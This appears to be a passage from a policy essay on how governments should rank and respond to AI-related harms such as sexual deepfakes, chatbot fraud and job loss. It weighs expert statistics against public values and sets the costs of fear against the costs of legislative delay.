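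In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues argue that people's fears express their values, including views about who should bear a danger and who should be free to impose it. An expert who counts only deaths or dollars is also making a value judgment, that nothing else matters. A sexual deepfake may cost its target no money, so a ranking by financial losses would put it below a stolen card number. Few parents would accept that ranking, even if the statistics were better.

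The two sides partly agree, since Kuran and Sunstein also want policy to reflect people's considered values, as long as it gets the facts right. One way to separate values from factual mistakes is to ask whether a priority would survive if people knew the facts. Most Americans think older people are the most likely to fall for online scams, and that belief would probably weaken if they saw that younger adults lose money at least as often. Anger about fake sexual images of children would not weaken if people learned that one teenager in twenty is a target rather than one in five.

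Kahan and Slovic's deeper objection is that facts and values can't be neatly separated, because people's values shape which facts they believe. A person who distrusts large companies may find evidence against data centres more convincing than someone who admires those companies. If so, a website of accurate figures will persuade fewer people than Sunstein hopes. Information experiments on workers give Sunstein mild support, since workers who learned how automatable their jobs were changed their plans, but people's worldviews divide them less over jobs than over pollution or guns.

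The argument for leaving priorities to experts is also weaker for AI than it was for pollution. The EPA's staff had years of data about air and water. AI exposure scores for jobs differ so much that an expert panel would have no agreed figure to follow. The panel would have to settle disputes by judgement, which makes it harder to justify overruling everybody else's judgement.

### The cost of fear, and the cost of waiting

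Fear is also a harm in itself, even when the danger never arrives. Workers who expect to lose their jobs have reason to spend less and save more. If ten million workers each cut their spending by $100 a month, businesses lose $12 billion a year in sales, and some may lay people off. A government would therefore have to deal with the effects of exaggerated fear of layoffs even if it considered that fear irrational. It could reduce those effects by correcting people's estimates or by making a layoff less frightening, for example with more generous unemployment pay. The second approach works even if the workers turn out to be right about losing their jobs.

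Waiting for measurements is also risky if a harm grows quickly. Hung and colleagues found enacted measures that took up to 664 days, or about 22 months, to pass. Suppose a new kind of fraud has 1,000 victims a month and that number doubles every six months. If lawmakers start at once and take 22 months, there will be about 12,000 victims a month when the law passes. If they first collect a year of data, there will be about 50,000. But if the fraud stops growing on its own, the lawmakers who started at once will have spent nearly two years on a minor problem.

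*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises officials neither to dismiss harms because the data are incomplete nor to claim more certainty than they have. One way to follow that advice is to match the response to how fast a harm is changing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes that governments only monitor rare types of incident, and investigate those that are spreading rapidly or have become common with nothing to contain them. Under that approach, chatbot-assisted fraud and sexual deepfakes would have been among the top priorities early on.

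The approach works less well for job loss, because the databases used for warning contain hardly any record of it. Governments could instead agree in advance on what would trigger help, such as a set rise in unemployment among office clerks in a region. Such a trigger costs little if the layoffs never come, and lawmakers don't have to judge beforehand whether workers' fears are justified.
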